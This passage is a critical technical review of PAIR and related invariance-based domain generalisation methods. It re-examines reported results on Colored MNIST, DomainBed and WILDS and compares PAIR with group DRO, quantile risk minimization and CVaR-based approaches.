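PAIR-s, the selection half of PAIR, adds the training losses to the decision. Chen and colleagues reason that the penalties express a method's assumptions about what stays stable, and so carry information that validation accuracy lacks. The procedure has five steps:

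1. At each logged training step, multiply every loss by its preference, after scaling the preferences to add up to 1. The sum of the products is the score.
2. Discard the early steps of each run, so that only networks close to convergence remain. In the main experiments this leaves the last five logged steps on Colored MNIST and the last ten on the other datasets, out of about 50.
3. Pick one step from each run by its score.
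4. Discard the runs whose validation accuracy is less than halfway between the lowest and the highest.
5. Pick the final model from the remaining runs by its score.

Chen and colleagues write that steps 3 and 5 choose the maximum score. Taken literally, this is backwards, because a high score means high losses. An example with preferences $(1, 100)$ shows the effect.

| Model | Average loss | Penalty | Products | Score before scaling |
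|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.20 and 2.00 | 2.20 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.003 | 0.30 and 0.30 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.001 | 0.35 and 0.10 | 0.45 |

Maximizing the score selects A, which has by far the largest penalty, while minimizing it selects C. The intended rule is almost certainly to minimize the score, or equivalently to maximize its negative, but users should check the sign in the code before relying on it.

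With either sign, the PAIR-s score is a weighted sum of the losses, which is the way of combining them that PAIR was designed to replace. Chen and colleagues say that PAIR-s selects the model that best satisfies the preferred ratio, but the score does not measure this. The model that best satisfies the ratio is B, because its two products are equal, and EPO's divergence $\mu$ would identify it.

The score is also noisy, because it uses losses from a single training batch. Chen and colleagues name this as the main limitation and suggest spending more time on evaluation. In the two-bit version of the original task, with squared loss and DomainBed's default batch size of 64, sampling noise gives the invariant predictor an average IRMv1 penalty of 0.0059, more than the ERM predictor's true penalty of 0.0036. Evaluating on the fifth of the data that DomainBed holds out, about 4,700 images per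 environment, would reduce the noise to 0.00008. This adds little computation, because selection happens only once per saved model.

### What PAIR-s gains and loses

Chen and colleagues tested PAIR-s on three DomainBed datasets: Colored MNIST; PACS, which contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes; and TerraIncognita, which contains camera-trap photographs of animals from four locations. They tested on each environment in turn, using a network trained on the others. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after adding PAIR-s to training-domain validation. DANN trains features from which a second network cannot identify the environment.

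| Method | Colored MNIST, worst | Colored MNIST, average | PACS, worst | PACS, average | TerraIncognita, worst | TerraIncognita, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DANN | 10.0 → 10.9 | 51.5 → 51.9 | 72.3 → 73.0 | 82.5 → 83.3 | 35.6 → 38.7 | 44.9 → 44.5 |
| Group DRO | 9.9 → 13.0 | 51.8 → 53.0 | 77.1 → 78.2 | 84.1 → 84.4 | 40.0 → 40.0 | 46.6 → 46.6 |
| IRMv1 | 9.9 → 24.2 | 51.6 → 52.2 | 73.1 → 80.4 | 83.5 → 85.1 | 35.6 → 37.0 | 44.9 → 41.1 |
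| Fishr | 9.9 → 22.6 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 79.1 → 80.2 | 85.6 → 85.6 | 40.4 → 40.7 | 47.0 → 47.7 |

PAIR-s produces its largest gain for IRMv1 on Colored MNIST, where accuracy in the worst environment rises from 9.9% to 24.2%. That is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the selected network still relies on colour. Accuracy in the other two environments falls by 4.9 and 7.8 points. With test-domain validation, IRMv1 reaches 59.4% in the worst environment, so PAIR-s closes less than a third of the gap between the two validation rules.

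The result for IRMv1 on PACS is more useful because the worst environment improves by 7.3 points and the average also rises. On TerraIncognita, IRMv1 gains 1.4 points in the worst environment but loses 3.8 on average. Most of the other changes are small compared with the variation between the three repeats.

In Chen and colleagues' full results, PAIR-s does not always improve performance in the worst environment, although their main text states that it does for all methods in all setups. Worst-environment performance does not change for group DRO on TerraIncognita. On Colored MNIST, adding PAIR-s to test-domain validation lowers it by 4.3 points for group DRO and 2.6 for DANN.

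The networks for PACS and TerraIncognita also start from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) warns that such weights may already contain information resembling the test environment. Accuracy on these two datasets may therefore partly reflect ImageNet training.

The design does not show how much of the gain comes from the score. DomainBed's training-domain rule can select any logged step, including one from before a penalty takes effect. For Fishr, the random search delays the penalty by up to 5,000 steps, the full length of training. A network saved before the penalty starts is an ERM network, and it is likely to be selected because its validation accuracy is high. PAIR-s excludes most of these networks in step 2, before it uses the score to choose among the rest. Chen and colleagues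 do not report results for the late-step filter alone, which would be a simple and informative baseline.

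## What the experiments show

Chen and colleagues made two comparisons on Colored MNIST and on real data from WILDS. They compared PAIR with each penalty alone, which is necessary to credit its results to the combination of penalties. They also compared EPO with a well-tuned weighted sum of the same losses, which is necessary to credit the results to EPO.

### Colored MNIST

Each run trained a four-layer network for 500 epochs on one version of the task, with ten runs per setting. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of test accuracy over the ten runs, in per cent. For PAIR-o, the loss weights come from the last layer's gradients. The oracle is a reference network trained without the colour cue.

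| Method | Original | Modified |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.1 ± 0.9 | 73.3 ± 0.9 |
| IRMv1 | 67.3 ± 1.9 | 76.8 ± 3.2 |
| V-REx | 68.6 ± 0.7 | 82.9 ± 1.3 |
| Weighted-sum IRMX | 65.8 ± 2.9 | 81.6 ± 2.0 |
| PAIR-o | 69.2 ± 0.7 | 83.7 ± 1.2 |
| Oracle | 72.2 ± 0.2 | 86.5 ± 0.3 |
| Best possible without colour | 75 | 90 |

On the original task, every penalty raises accuracy by about 50 points over ERM. On the modified task, IRMv1 gains only 3.5 points, while the methods that include V-REx gain between 8 and 10. This agrees with the two-bit theory, in which the V-REx penalty repairs a defect of IRMv1 at low label noise. The theory does not predict these accuracies, because in the two-bit calculation the ERM, IRM$_{\mathcal{S}}$ and invariant predictors were all 90% accurate on the modified task. A real network cannot recognise every digit clearly, and it probably uses colour for the unclear ones.

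V-REx alone scores 0.6 and 0.8 points below PAIR-o on the two tasks. The standard errors of these differences are about 0.3 and 0.6, so ten runs are too few to establish either. When Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison on other hardware, the differences shrank to 0.3 points on each task. PAIR-o's lead over IRMv1 and the weighted sum is more secure, at 2 to 7 points.

The weighted sum does worse than V-REx alone. This should not happen in a complete search, because V-REx is a weighted sum of the three losses with a weight of zero on IRMv1. But the experiment used a single weight for both penalties, chosen from five values between 10 and 100,000, so the search could not lower the weight on IRMv1 without also lowering the weight on V-REx. The low score is therefore due to the restricted search at least as much as to any limit of weighted sums.

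The settings for every method came from a search that used held-out data from the test distribution, which a real user would not have. All the methods had this advantage, so the ranking may still hold, but the absolute accuracies are optimistic.

PAIR-o is within 3 points of the oracle on each Colored MNIST task, so other methods can improve on it only slightly. The benchmark is now mainly useful for checking whether a method works at all.

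### Six WILDS datasets

Most WILDS datasets include a validation environment that differs from both the training and the test environments, so users can choose settings without test data. Chen and colleagues compared PAIR-o with eight methods, including CORAL, which matches feature statistics across environments, and LISA, which mixes pairs of training examples. The last column of the table gives the best result among CORAL, LISA, Fish and group DRO. They used ten runs for Camelyon17, five for PovertyMap and three for each of the other datasets.

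| Dataset and measure | ERM | IRMv1 | V-REx | Weighted-sum IRMX | PAIR-o | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 70.3 ± 6.4 | 64.2 ± 8.1 | 71.5 ± 8.3 | 67.0 ± 6.6 | 74.0 ± 7.0 | LISA, 74.7 ± 6.1 |
| CivilComments, worst-group accuracy | 56.0 ± 3.6 | 66.3 ± 2.1 | 64.9 ± 1.2 | 74.3 ± 0.8 | 75.2 ± 0.7 | Fish, 73.9 ± 0.2 |
| FMoW, worst-region accuracy | 32.3 ± 1.3 | 30.0 ± 1.4 | 27.2 ± 0.8 | 33.7 ± 0.8 | 35.5 ± 1.1 | Fish, 34.6 ± 0.5 |
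| iWildCam, macro F1 | 30.8 ± 1.3 | 15.1 ± 4.9 | 27.6 ± 0.7 | 26.6 ± 0.9 | 27.9 ± 0.7 | CORAL, 32.7 ± 0.2 |
| PovertyMap, worst-group correlation | 0.45 ± 0.06 | 0.43 ± 0.07 | 0.40 ± 0.06 | 0.45 ± 0.04 | 0.47 ± 0.06 | LISA, 0.48 ± 0.07 |
| RxRx1, accuracy | 29.9 ± 0.4 | 8.2 ± 0.8 | 7.5 ± 0.8 | 28.7 ± 0.2 | 28.8 ± 0.1 | LISA, 31.9 ± 0.8 |

PAIR-o has the best average rank of the nine methods, 2.17, and never ranks below third. The paper lists LISA second with 2.67, although the scores in its table give LISA an average rank of 3.00. PAIR-o comes first on only two datasets, CivilComments and FMoW. Average rank also doesn't show how large the differences are. On Camelyon17, PAIR-o ranks third, 0.7 points behind LISA, but single runs vary by about 7 points. Even its 3.7-point lead over ERM there has a standard error of 3 points.

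ERM scores higher than PAIR-o on iWildCam and RxRx1, the two datasets on which PAIR-o trained with a frozen featurizer. Weighted-sum IRMX also scores lower than ERM on both, so freezing may not fully explain the gap.

The large gains over IRMv1 and V-REx are hard to interpret. Most of the baseline scores come from earlier papers, whereas Chen and colleagues ran IRMX and PAIR-o in the Fish code, which begins with ERM training. On RxRx1, IRMv1 and V-REx each score about 8%, yet IRMX, their weighted sum, scores 28.7%. Adding two penalties that each sharply reduce accuracy should not restore it, so the training recipe more likely explains the gain. iWildCam and PovertyMap, the two datasets on which they also ran V-REx in the Fish code, give a fairer comparison. V-REx came within 0.3 points of PAIR-o on iWildCam, but scored 0.40 against PAIR-o's 0.47 on PovertyMap.

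The comparison between PAIR-o and weighted-sum IRMX uses the same code and losses. PAIR-o scores higher on all six datasets, which is some evidence that EPO helps. The margins range from 0.1 points on RxRx1 to 7 points on Camelyon17, where the noise is greatest.

These scores date from 2022 and come from networks such as DenseNet-121 and DistilBERT. Larger pretrained models and targeted data augmentation have since achieved scores well above those in the table on several of these datasets, so the table is now useful only for comparing methods on the same network.

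### A wider search over fixed weights

Chen and colleagues also searched many more settings of the weighted sum on Colored MNIST. They varied the two penalty weights separately from 1 to a million, in factors of 10, and combined them with six lengths of pretraining, for 294 settings in all. A further search extended the weights to $10^{12}$. The best weighted sum did not beat PAIR-o at any length of pretraining. Picking the best of so many settings on data from the test distribution overstates the weighted sum's performance, which makes this result stronger evidence for PAIR-o. They also report that PAIR-o ended with lower IRMv1 and V-REx losses than the alternatives, without a large rise in the ERM loss.

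The optimizers differed, though, because the other methods used Adam with a single learning rate by default. Training a weighted sum with SGD and PAIR-o's two learning rates would show whether EPO itself causes the difference in results.

Chen and colleagues tried nine pairs of weights on CivilComments and FMoW. The entries are worst-group accuracies for CivilComments and worst-region accuracies for FMoW, in per cent.

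| IRMv1 weight | CivilComments, V-REx weight 0.01 | 1 | 100 | FMoW, V-REx weight 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 72.5 | 73.8 | 73.1 | 33.6 | 34.2 | 34.4 |
| 1 | 73.5 | 74.3 | 73.2 | 30.3 | 33.8 | 33.7 |
| 100 | 72.1 | 70.1 | 74.3 | 21.3 | 21.0 | 13.1 |

PAIR-o scores 75.2% and 35.5%, about one point more than the best weighted sum on each dataset. With three runs per setting, neither gap reaches two standard errors. On FMoW, the best weighted sum also beats the 33.7% in the main comparison, so PAIR-o's lead falls from 1.8 points to 1.1.

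The best FMoW setting is in the corner of the grid with the smallest IRMv1 weight and the largest V-REx weight, so a better one may exist outside the grid. FMoW accuracy falls steeply as the IRMv1 weight grows, to 13.1% when both weights are 100. On CivilComments the choice of weights hardly matters, and one of the two best settings is again in a corner. A poor choice of weights can therefore sharply reduce accuracy on some data, and PAIR-o's most practical benefit may be that users don't have to search for good weights.

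### Adding other penalties to IRMv1

V-REx is not the only possible partner for IRMv1. Chen and colleagues also tried Fishr and four other penalties on Colored MNIST:

- **IB**, an information bottleneck, penalises the variance of the features.
- **CLOvE** penalises poor calibration, meaning a mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy.
- **IGA** penalises differences between the environments' average gradients.
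- **SD**, spectral decoupling, penalises large outputs.

The table gives accuracy averaged over the original and modified tasks. IRMv1 alone averages 72.1%.

| Penalty | Alone | With IRMv1, weighted sum | With IRMv1, PAIR-o |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 76.1 | 74.0 | 76.4 |
| Fishr | 73.3 | 73.6 | 74.6 |
| IB | 65.8 | 65.9 | 72.2 |
| IGA | 67.5 | 62.7 | 74.0 |
| SD | 69.5 | 71.9 | 71.2 |
| CLOvE | 64.9 | 72.0 | 70.4 |

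(For Fishr with PAIR-o, the paper prints 75.8 in one place and 74.6 in another. The gains it lists in both places match 74.6.)

Four of the six penalties make IRMv1 worse when added to it in a weighted sum. PAIR-o does better than the weighted sum with V-REx, Fishr, IB and IGA, and worse with SD and CLOvE. Its largest gain over the weighted sum is 11 points, with IGA. IRMv1 with V-REx is the only combination that matches V-REx alone.

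The gap between weighted sums and PAIR-o widens when more penalties are combined. A weighted sum of IRMv1, V-REx, Fishr and IB averaged 59.8%, and on the original task it scored 50.0%, no better than guessing. PAIR-o averaged 75.2% with the same four penalties. Penalties can differ in size by many orders of magnitude, and EPO evidently handled this much better than the weighted sums in this test. But the extra penalties helped very little, since V-REx alone averaged 76.1%. Even when PAIR-s was used to select the model, the four-penalty combination reached only 76.9%, the highest average in the experiment.

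Chen and colleagues suggest that a poor set of penalties may leave the desired solution off the Pareto front. This can explain the failures of IRMv1 with IB, because IB may not correct the defect that V-REx corrects, but it cannot explain why adding IB hurts when V-REx is already present. If a predictor is on the front for some set of losses, no other predictor can be at least as good on all of them and better on one. Another predictor can therefore dominate it after a loss is added only by tying with it on every original loss and beating it on the new one. In the two-bit environments, no other predictor ties with the invariant one on the ERM, IRMv1 and V-REx losses, so adding a fourth loss cannot remove it from the front.

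The harm must then come from the choice of point on the front or from the difficulty of reaching it. Chen and colleagues mention both possibilities, and they recommend using as few penalties as possible, preferably ones with theoretical guarantees.

### The sine regression

The regression test in which $Y = \sin(X_1) + 1$ and $X_2$ is spurious shows invariance visually instead of scoring it. In the harder version, each training environment is a Gaussian cloud of 2,500 points. The first is centred at $(-0.9, -2.2)$ and the second at $(1, 2)$, so $X_2$ is low in one and high in the other. Both environments contain values of $X_1$ between −2 and 2. In that range, an invariant predictor's output should not change with $X_2$.

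Chen and colleagues trained a three-layer network and examined its predictions over the square from −4 to 4 in both inputs. IRMv1, V-REx and weighted-sum IRMX each recovered part of the pattern when the environments were sampled uniformly, which is easier, but failed badly with the Gaussian clouds. PAIR recovered the pattern almost perfectly in both versions, with mean squared errors as low as 0.06 and 0.32.

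The second error is less impressive than it looks, because always predicting 1 gives an error of 0.44 over the same square. So in the Gaussian version, PAIR succeeds mostly in the central range, which is the only place the definition of invariance requires it to.

It is also unclear why PAIR succeeds. Without label noise, any network that fits the training points has all three losses near zero. The standard deviation of $X_2$ is only about 0.3 in each cloud, which leaves a wide band around $X_2 = 0$ with almost no data. A network that ignores $X_2$ in this band and one that depends on it can have the same three losses. So PAIR's advantage must come from the path training takes or from the choice among six preference vectors. The test compares the best run of each method, so it does not show how often PAIR succeeds.

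### Independent tests

The most direct outside test of PAIR measures calibration. Yoshida and Naganuma (2024), in *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration*, compared it with ERM and four other IRM methods. They sorted predictions into bins by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\big|,$$

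where $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$, $n$ is the total, and $\mathrm{acc}(b)$ and $\mathrm{conf}(b)$ are the accuracy and average confidence in the bin. If the relation between a model's output and the label is the same everywhere, a given confidence should be wrong by the same amount everywhere. They therefore treat a small variance of the ECE across environments as a sign of invariance.

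In the two-bit version of the original Colored MNIST task, the invariant predictor has an ECE of zero in every environment. The ERM predictor has an ECE of 0.043 in both training environments and 0.641 in the flipped test environment. Comparing ECE across environments therefore reveals the ERM predictor's dependence on colour only if the test environment is included. Its ECE is the same in the two training environments because it is too cautious in one and overconfident in the other by the same average amount.

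On Colored MNIST, Yoshida and Naganuma found that PAIR, IRMv1 and two other variants had similar calibration in the training and test environments, while ERM was overconfident in the test environment. They then ran tests on three DomainBed datasets: rotated digits, the PACS images and VLCS, which combines four photograph collections. The table gives the test accuracy in per cent and the variance of the ECE, with the spread over three runs.

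| Method | Accuracy: rotated digits | PACS | VLCS | ECE variance: rotated digits | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 88.3 ± 0.1 | 73.8 ± 3.9 | 70.0 ± 0.8 | 2.2 ± 1.0 | 19.9 ± 17.4 | 18.0 ± 2.5 |
| IRMv1 | 89.7 ± 2.3 | 76.9 ± 1.9 | 67.7 ± 2.0 | 3.6 ± 1.7 | 23.6 ± 1.8 | 66.0 ± 5.8 |
| IB with IRMv1 | 85.4 ± 1.3 | 75.5 ± 0.8 | 69.5 ± 0.5 | 0.2 ± 0.0 | 22.1 ± 6.4 | 5.8 ± 3.4 |
| PAIR | 82.7 ± 1.4 | 76.0 ± 1.6 | 67.9 ± 0.2 | 11.2 ± 3.0 | 6.2 ± 7.5 | 33.5 ± 19.7 |

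PAIR had the most consistent calibration of all six methods on PACS and the least consistent on the rotated digits. Averaged over the three datasets, its ECE variance was 17.0, better than IRMv1's 31.1 but worse than ERM's 13.4. Combining IRMv1 with IB gave 9.4. However, this was one of the less accurate IRMv1 combinations on Colored MNIST, so the best penalty depends on the data and the measure.

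Yoshida and Naganuma stopped training each method when it reached a set accuracy on data from the training environments. They chose that threshold to make the test accuracies as similar as possible, so the accuracies should not be read as a ranking. They also trained every method with Adam, which can distort the direction that EPO calculates. Their test may therefore understate how well PAIR performs with its recommended optimizer and a full balance phase.

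Small training choices can outweigh the differences between methods. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues trained seven IRM methods, not including PAIR, on Colored MNIST. They first used all 50,000 images in each batch, as in the original IRM code, and then used batches of 1,000. They averaged accuracy over a range of test environments.

| Method | Full batch | Batches of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 67.1 | 68.3 |
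| REx | 67.4 | 68.4 |
| Fishr | 67.9 | 68.7 |
| Average of seven methods | 67.0 | 68.4 |

The gap between the best and the worst of the seven shrank from 2.5 points to 1.1. The average gain of 1.4 points is larger than PAIR-o's lead over V-REx in the earlier table. A comparison that doesn't tune the batch size for each method can therefore easily produce a difference of that size.

The DomainBed study of 2021 had already found that ERM performed as well as the best methods when all were tuned with equal care. Chen and colleagues note that newer methods, such as Fishr, have since beaten ERM under DomainBed's rules.

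Yoshida and Slavakis prove a bound that helps to explain why IRM penalties often fail to beat well-tuned ERM. If the risks of the training environments add up to at most $\delta$, the IRMv1 penalty in each environment is at most $2L\delta$, where $L$ limits how fast the derivative can change with the multiplier. With squared loss and outputs near $\pm 1$, $L$ is about 1, so a total risk of 0.01 keeps every penalty below about 0.02. The bound holds whichever features the network uses, so it quantifies how much memorisation weakens the penalty. Yoshida and Slavakis also propose two penalties that extrapolate between environments as REx does, and they report better accuracy and calibration with them than with existing IRM variants.

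### Recent applications and language models

Recent applied work mostly uses the penalties one at a time. In *Domain Generalization for Time Series*, Yahia, Figliuzzi and colleagues (2026) predicted damaging drill vibrations from surface measurements. They trained on six wells and tested on three from other fields. The IRMv1 penalty lowered the error by 12%, 7% and 7% on the three test wells, averaged over five runs. Adversarial training, as in DANN, lowered it by 10%, 13% and 9%. Both models recognised far more of the severe vibrations than the baseline.

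The penalty may not account for all of IRMv1's improvement over the baseline. The baseline ends in a single output layer, whereas the IRMv1 model ends in a further network of several layers. An IRMv1 model with its penalty weight set to zero would have been a cleaner baseline. Yahia and colleagues also chose the architecture by searching with the adversarial model, which may have favoured that model over IRMv1.

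*RMBRec* (2026), a study of recommender systems, compares three invariance penalties and favours REx as the more stable choice. The variant it calls IRMv2 performed worst. The paper attributes this to the variant's fixed classifier, but that explanation is doubtful because standard IRMv1 also fixes its classifier at 1.

PAIR's only evidence on language comes from a small classifier on CivilComments. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, tested IRM and V-REx on a generative model. They trained LLaMA-2-7B, a model from 2023, to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning, with mathematics, medicine, law and science as the four environments.

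Cheng and colleagues' method uses sets of matched problems that share one logical structure but differ in subject, and weakens each parameter update that conflicts between subjects. Another baseline, Pareto-GS, is a multi-objective method that solves for a combination of the gradients at every step. The table gives accuracy in per cent on problems unlike the training data. The "plain average" row uses the matched problems without weakening any updates, and Cheng and colleagues report it for three of the four benchmarks.

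| Training method | ARB | LogiQA 2.0 | ReClor | MATH, new domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 65.1 | 61.2 | 70.3 | 58.4 |
| IRM | 69.1 | 64.3 | 72.7 | 60.8 |
| V-REx | 69.8 | 64.9 | 73.1 | 61.3 |
| Pareto-GS | 73.2 | 69.3 | 76.5 | 65.8 |
| Matched problems, plain average | 75.1 | 70.4 | 78.4 | – |
| Matched problems, full method | 79.4 | 74.8 | 82.1 | 71.6 |

On average, IRM gains 3.0 points over ERM and V-REx gains 3.5. V-REx is slightly ahead of IRM on every benchmark, but by no more than the spread between runs. Both take more than 1.5 times as long to train as ERM. Pareto-GS gains 7.5 points over ERM and takes 2.5 times as long to train. This shows that a multi-objective solver can work on a model of this size, but the experiment does not test EPO or a combination of invariance penalties.

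The most informative row is the plain average, which weights the gradients of several environments equally and is therefore ERM. Yet on matched problems it beats V-REx by more than 5 points. Either the IRM and V-REx baselines were trained without the matched problems, or the penalties hurt performance on them. In both cases, better-designed environments helped more than an invariance penalty.

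## Other ways to trade average risk against invariance

PAIR trades a higher average loss for lower invariance penalties. This can be a bad trade, for example when the training data contain no harmful spurious feature or when label noise differs between environments. Other methods rank the aims differently, use only the environments' risks, or measure stability in another way. Each makes its own assumption about how the test environment can differ from the training environments.

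### Keeping the lowest average risk

PAIR's default preferences come close to minimising the average loss among predictors with zero penalties. Sener and Koltun (2023), in *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk*, reverse this order. They minimise an invariance penalty $P$ only among models that already have the lowest average loss:

$$\min_f P(f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f \in \arg\min_{f'} L_{\mathrm{ERM}}(f').$$

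Sener and Koltun were motivated by a pattern in the WILDS results. CORAL had a smaller performance gap than ERM between familiar and new environments on seven of nine datasets, but it scored lower than ERM in the new environments on seven of nine. They suspect that training with a penalty reduced overall accuracy so much that the smaller gap did not help.

A deep network rarely reaches an exact minimum, so their algorithm limits each update instead. At step $t$, the update may differ from the ERM gradient by at most $D/\sqrt{t}$ on average, where $D$ is a constant. Early updates can therefore put more weight on reducing the penalty, while late ones almost match the ERM gradient. In practice, each parameter moves either along its ERM gradient or in the opposite direction. A short iterative calculation sets the probability of each move based on its effect on the penalty and its distance from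 the environments' gradients.

In the two-bit environments, this method cannot find the invariant predictor. With exact losses, only the ERM predictor has the lowest average risk, so the penalty cannot affect which predictor is chosen. Sener and Koltun acknowledge that their formulation is not sensible when the training data contain a strong nuisance signal that a good model must ignore. They address problems in which one model can do well in both the training and the test environments.

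A large network offers more parameter settings to choose from at the same training loss. But if the network memorises its training labels, the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties cannot distinguish between these settings, whereas a penalty on feature statistics, such as CORAL's, still can.

The method raised V-REx's average accuracy on seven DomainBed datasets from 65.6% to 67.7%, compared with 66.6% for ERM. More than half of this gain comes from DomainNet, a collection of images in six styles, where plain V-REx does badly. On Colored MNIST the method reached 52.7% and ERM 51.5%, so the networks evidently still relied on colour. The method also improved CORAL's score on all seven WILDS datasets tested. Sener and Koltun count six on which it also beats ERM, but the correct count from their table is five, since ERM is 0.1 points ahead on Amazon reviews.

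The method needs a separate gradient for each environment, which made an epoch of CORAL training take 1.6 to 4.6 times as long. IRMv1 already computes these gradients, so the method adds little computation to it. The method is preferable to PAIR when a single model should be accurate in every environment, for example when hospitals use different scanners but the signs of disease are the same.

### Minimising the worst environment's risk

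Group DRO drops the invariance penalties and treats each environment's risk as an objective. It minimises the largest one, which is Tchebycheff scaling with equal preferences:

$$\min_f \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} R_e(f) = \min_f \max_{\lambda_e \ge 0,\ \sum_e \lambda_e = 1} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} \lambda_e R_e(f).$$

The right-hand side shows the assumption that the test environment is a mixture of the training environments. If it is, its risk cannot exceed the largest training risk. The assumption holds for a hospital whose patients are a new mix of the groups seen at the training hospitals, but not for the flipped environment in Colored MNIST.

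Unequal noise affects group DRO less than V-REx when one predictor is best in every environment. In the earlier regression example, where $X_1$ is the only input, the predictor $X_1$ has the lowest risk in both environments, so it also minimises the larger of the two risks. But if the environments have different best predictors, the noisiest environment can dominate training because its risk stays the highest.

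### Minimising a quantile of the risk

Worst cases may be too rare to justify the accuracy lost in preparing for them. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, assume that the training and test environments are independent draws from one distribution $Q$. They then look for the lowest risk level $t$ that a predictor meets with probability at least $q$:

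$$\min_{f,\,t}\; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr_{e \sim Q}\big(R_e(f) \le t\big) \ge q.$$

At $q = 0.5$ this minimises the median risk, and at $q = 1$ the worst risk, apart from environments with probability zero. Since $Q$ is unknown, the algorithm fits a smooth distribution to the training risks and minimises its $q$-quantile. If the fitted distribution is Gaussian, the objective is

$$\hat\mu(f) + \Phi^{-1}(q)\,\hat\sigma(f),$$

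where $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the mean and the sample standard deviation of the training risks, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The smooth distribution extends beyond the largest training risk, so this method can extrapolate as REx does.

The objective resembles V-REx but uses the standard deviation instead of the variance. The standard deviation, unlike the variance, does not flatten out near zero, so a finite weight can recover the invariant predictor exactly. For two environments with larger risk $R_{\max}$ and smaller risk $R_{\min}$, writing $k = \Phi^{-1}(q)$ gives

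$$\hat\mu + k\hat\sigma = \Big(\tfrac12 + \tfrac{k}{\sqrt2}\Big) R_{\max} + \Big(\tfrac12 - \tfrac{k}{\sqrt2}\Big) R_{\min},$$

which is the minimax REx objective. On the original two-bit task, the solution follows the sign of the shape once $q$ exceeds about 0.92. It is exactly the invariant predictor once $1 - q$ falls below about $4 \times 10^{-7}$. On the modified task, exact recovery requires $1 - q$ to be below about $4 \times 10^{-15}$.

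Two environments are too few to interpret such levels as probabilities. Eastwood and colleagues note that with few environments, $q$ still controls how cautious the predictor is, but its meaning is less precise.

### When the quantile method finds the causal predictor

As $q$ approaches 1, the method converges to the predictor with the lowest risk among those whose risk is equal in all training environments. Eastwood and colleagues prove that for linear predictors with squared error, this is the causal predictor if three further conditions hold:

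- The label is $Y = \beta^\top X + N$, where $X$ contains the observed inputs and $N$ is noise.
- The causal predictor $\beta^\top X$ has the same risk in every environment.
- No other coefficients change the risk by the same amount in every environment without raising it.

The last condition nearly restates the conclusion, so the theorem is mainly useful for the cases that satisfy it. One such case is an experiment that fixes each variable affected by $Y$ at a non-zero value, or shifts it, in one environment. The remaining inputs only need to vary enough for regression to separate their effects. The REx theorem requires three interventions on every input because it has to exclude all other equal-risk predictors, including those with higher risk.

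Eastwood and colleagues illustrate the conditions with the regression $Y = X_1 + N_Y$ and $X_2 = Y + N_2$. The squared error of $b_1 X_1 + b_2 X_2$ is

$$(b_1 + b_2 - 1)^2 \sigma_1^2 + (b_2 - 1)^2 \sigma_Y^2 + b_2^2 \sigma_2^2,$$

where $\sigma_1^2$, $\sigma_Y^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ are the variances of $X_1$, $N_Y$ and $N_2$. If only $\sigma_2^2$ changes between environments, equal risk requires $b_2 = 0$, and the lowest risk is then at $b_1 = 1$, the causal predictor.

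Eastwood and colleagues state that if only $\sigma_1^2$ changes, the method recovers the causal predictor whenever $\sigma_Y < \sigma_2$. This is wrong, because equal risk then requires only $b_1 + b_2 = 1$, and the lowest risk under that constraint is at $b_2 = \sigma_Y^2/(\sigma_Y^2 + \sigma_2^2)$. With $\sigma_Y^2 = 1$ and $\sigma_2^2 = 4$, the solution is $0.8 X_1 + 0.2 X_2$, which has an error of 0.8, compared with 1 for the causal predictor. ERM finds the same solution, and IRM does not rule it out, because the training data contain no evidence that $X_2$ is unstable.

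When the label noise $\sigma_Y^2$ changes, the method selects $X_2$, the effect of $Y$, as V-REx does. Eastwood and colleagues argue that this can be the right choice for a user who wants steady performance instead of causal knowledge. The error from predicting with $X_1$ grows without limit as the label noise grows, while the error from predicting with $X_2$ stays at $\sigma_2^2$. The argument holds only if $\sigma_2^2$ stays the same in future environments.

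### Results with many environments

Estimating quantiles requires many environments, and iWildCam has 243 camera locations for training and 48 for testing. Training at $q = 0.9$ gave an average test risk of 0.98, compared with 1.31 for ERM. The 90th percentile of the test risks was 1.81, compared with 2.73 for ERM and 3.36 for group DRO. Even the worst test risk was higher for group DRO (5.54) than for ERM (5.25), so a low worst risk in training did not extend to new locations.

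The choice of $q$ matters a great deal, since training at $q = 0.25$ raised the average test risk to 2.03. On Colored MNIST with ERM pretraining, the quantile method reached 71.4% and V-REx 71.6%, as expected from their similar objectives.

Eastwood and colleagues concede that real environments are rarely independent draws from one distribution. They suggest collecting data in a way that makes this assumption more realistic, for instance by sampling 100 US hospitals at random before deploying a system to every US hospital. Quantile risk minimization is preferable to PAIR when such a sample exists and an occasional failure is acceptable.

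### Leaving the choice to the user

The people who train a model may not know where others will use it or how risk-averse those users want to be. In *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning*, Singh, Chau and colleagues (2024) therefore train a single network $h(x, r)$ that takes the level of risk aversion $r$ as an extra input, which the user sets at deployment.

For each $r$ between 0 and 1, the network should minimise the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is roughly the average risk over the worst fraction $1 - r$ of the environments:

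$$\mathrm{CVaR}_r(f) = \max_{\lambda} \sum_e \lambda_e R_e(f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le \lambda_e \le \frac{1}{(1-r)\,m}, \quad \sum_e \lambda_e = 1.$$

At $r = 0$, all $m$ environments get equal weight, as in ERM. As $r$ approaches 1, all the weight can go to the worst environment, as in group DRO. Singh and colleagues considered letting users weight the environments freely, but those weights are hard to interpret, and users might favour the easy environments.

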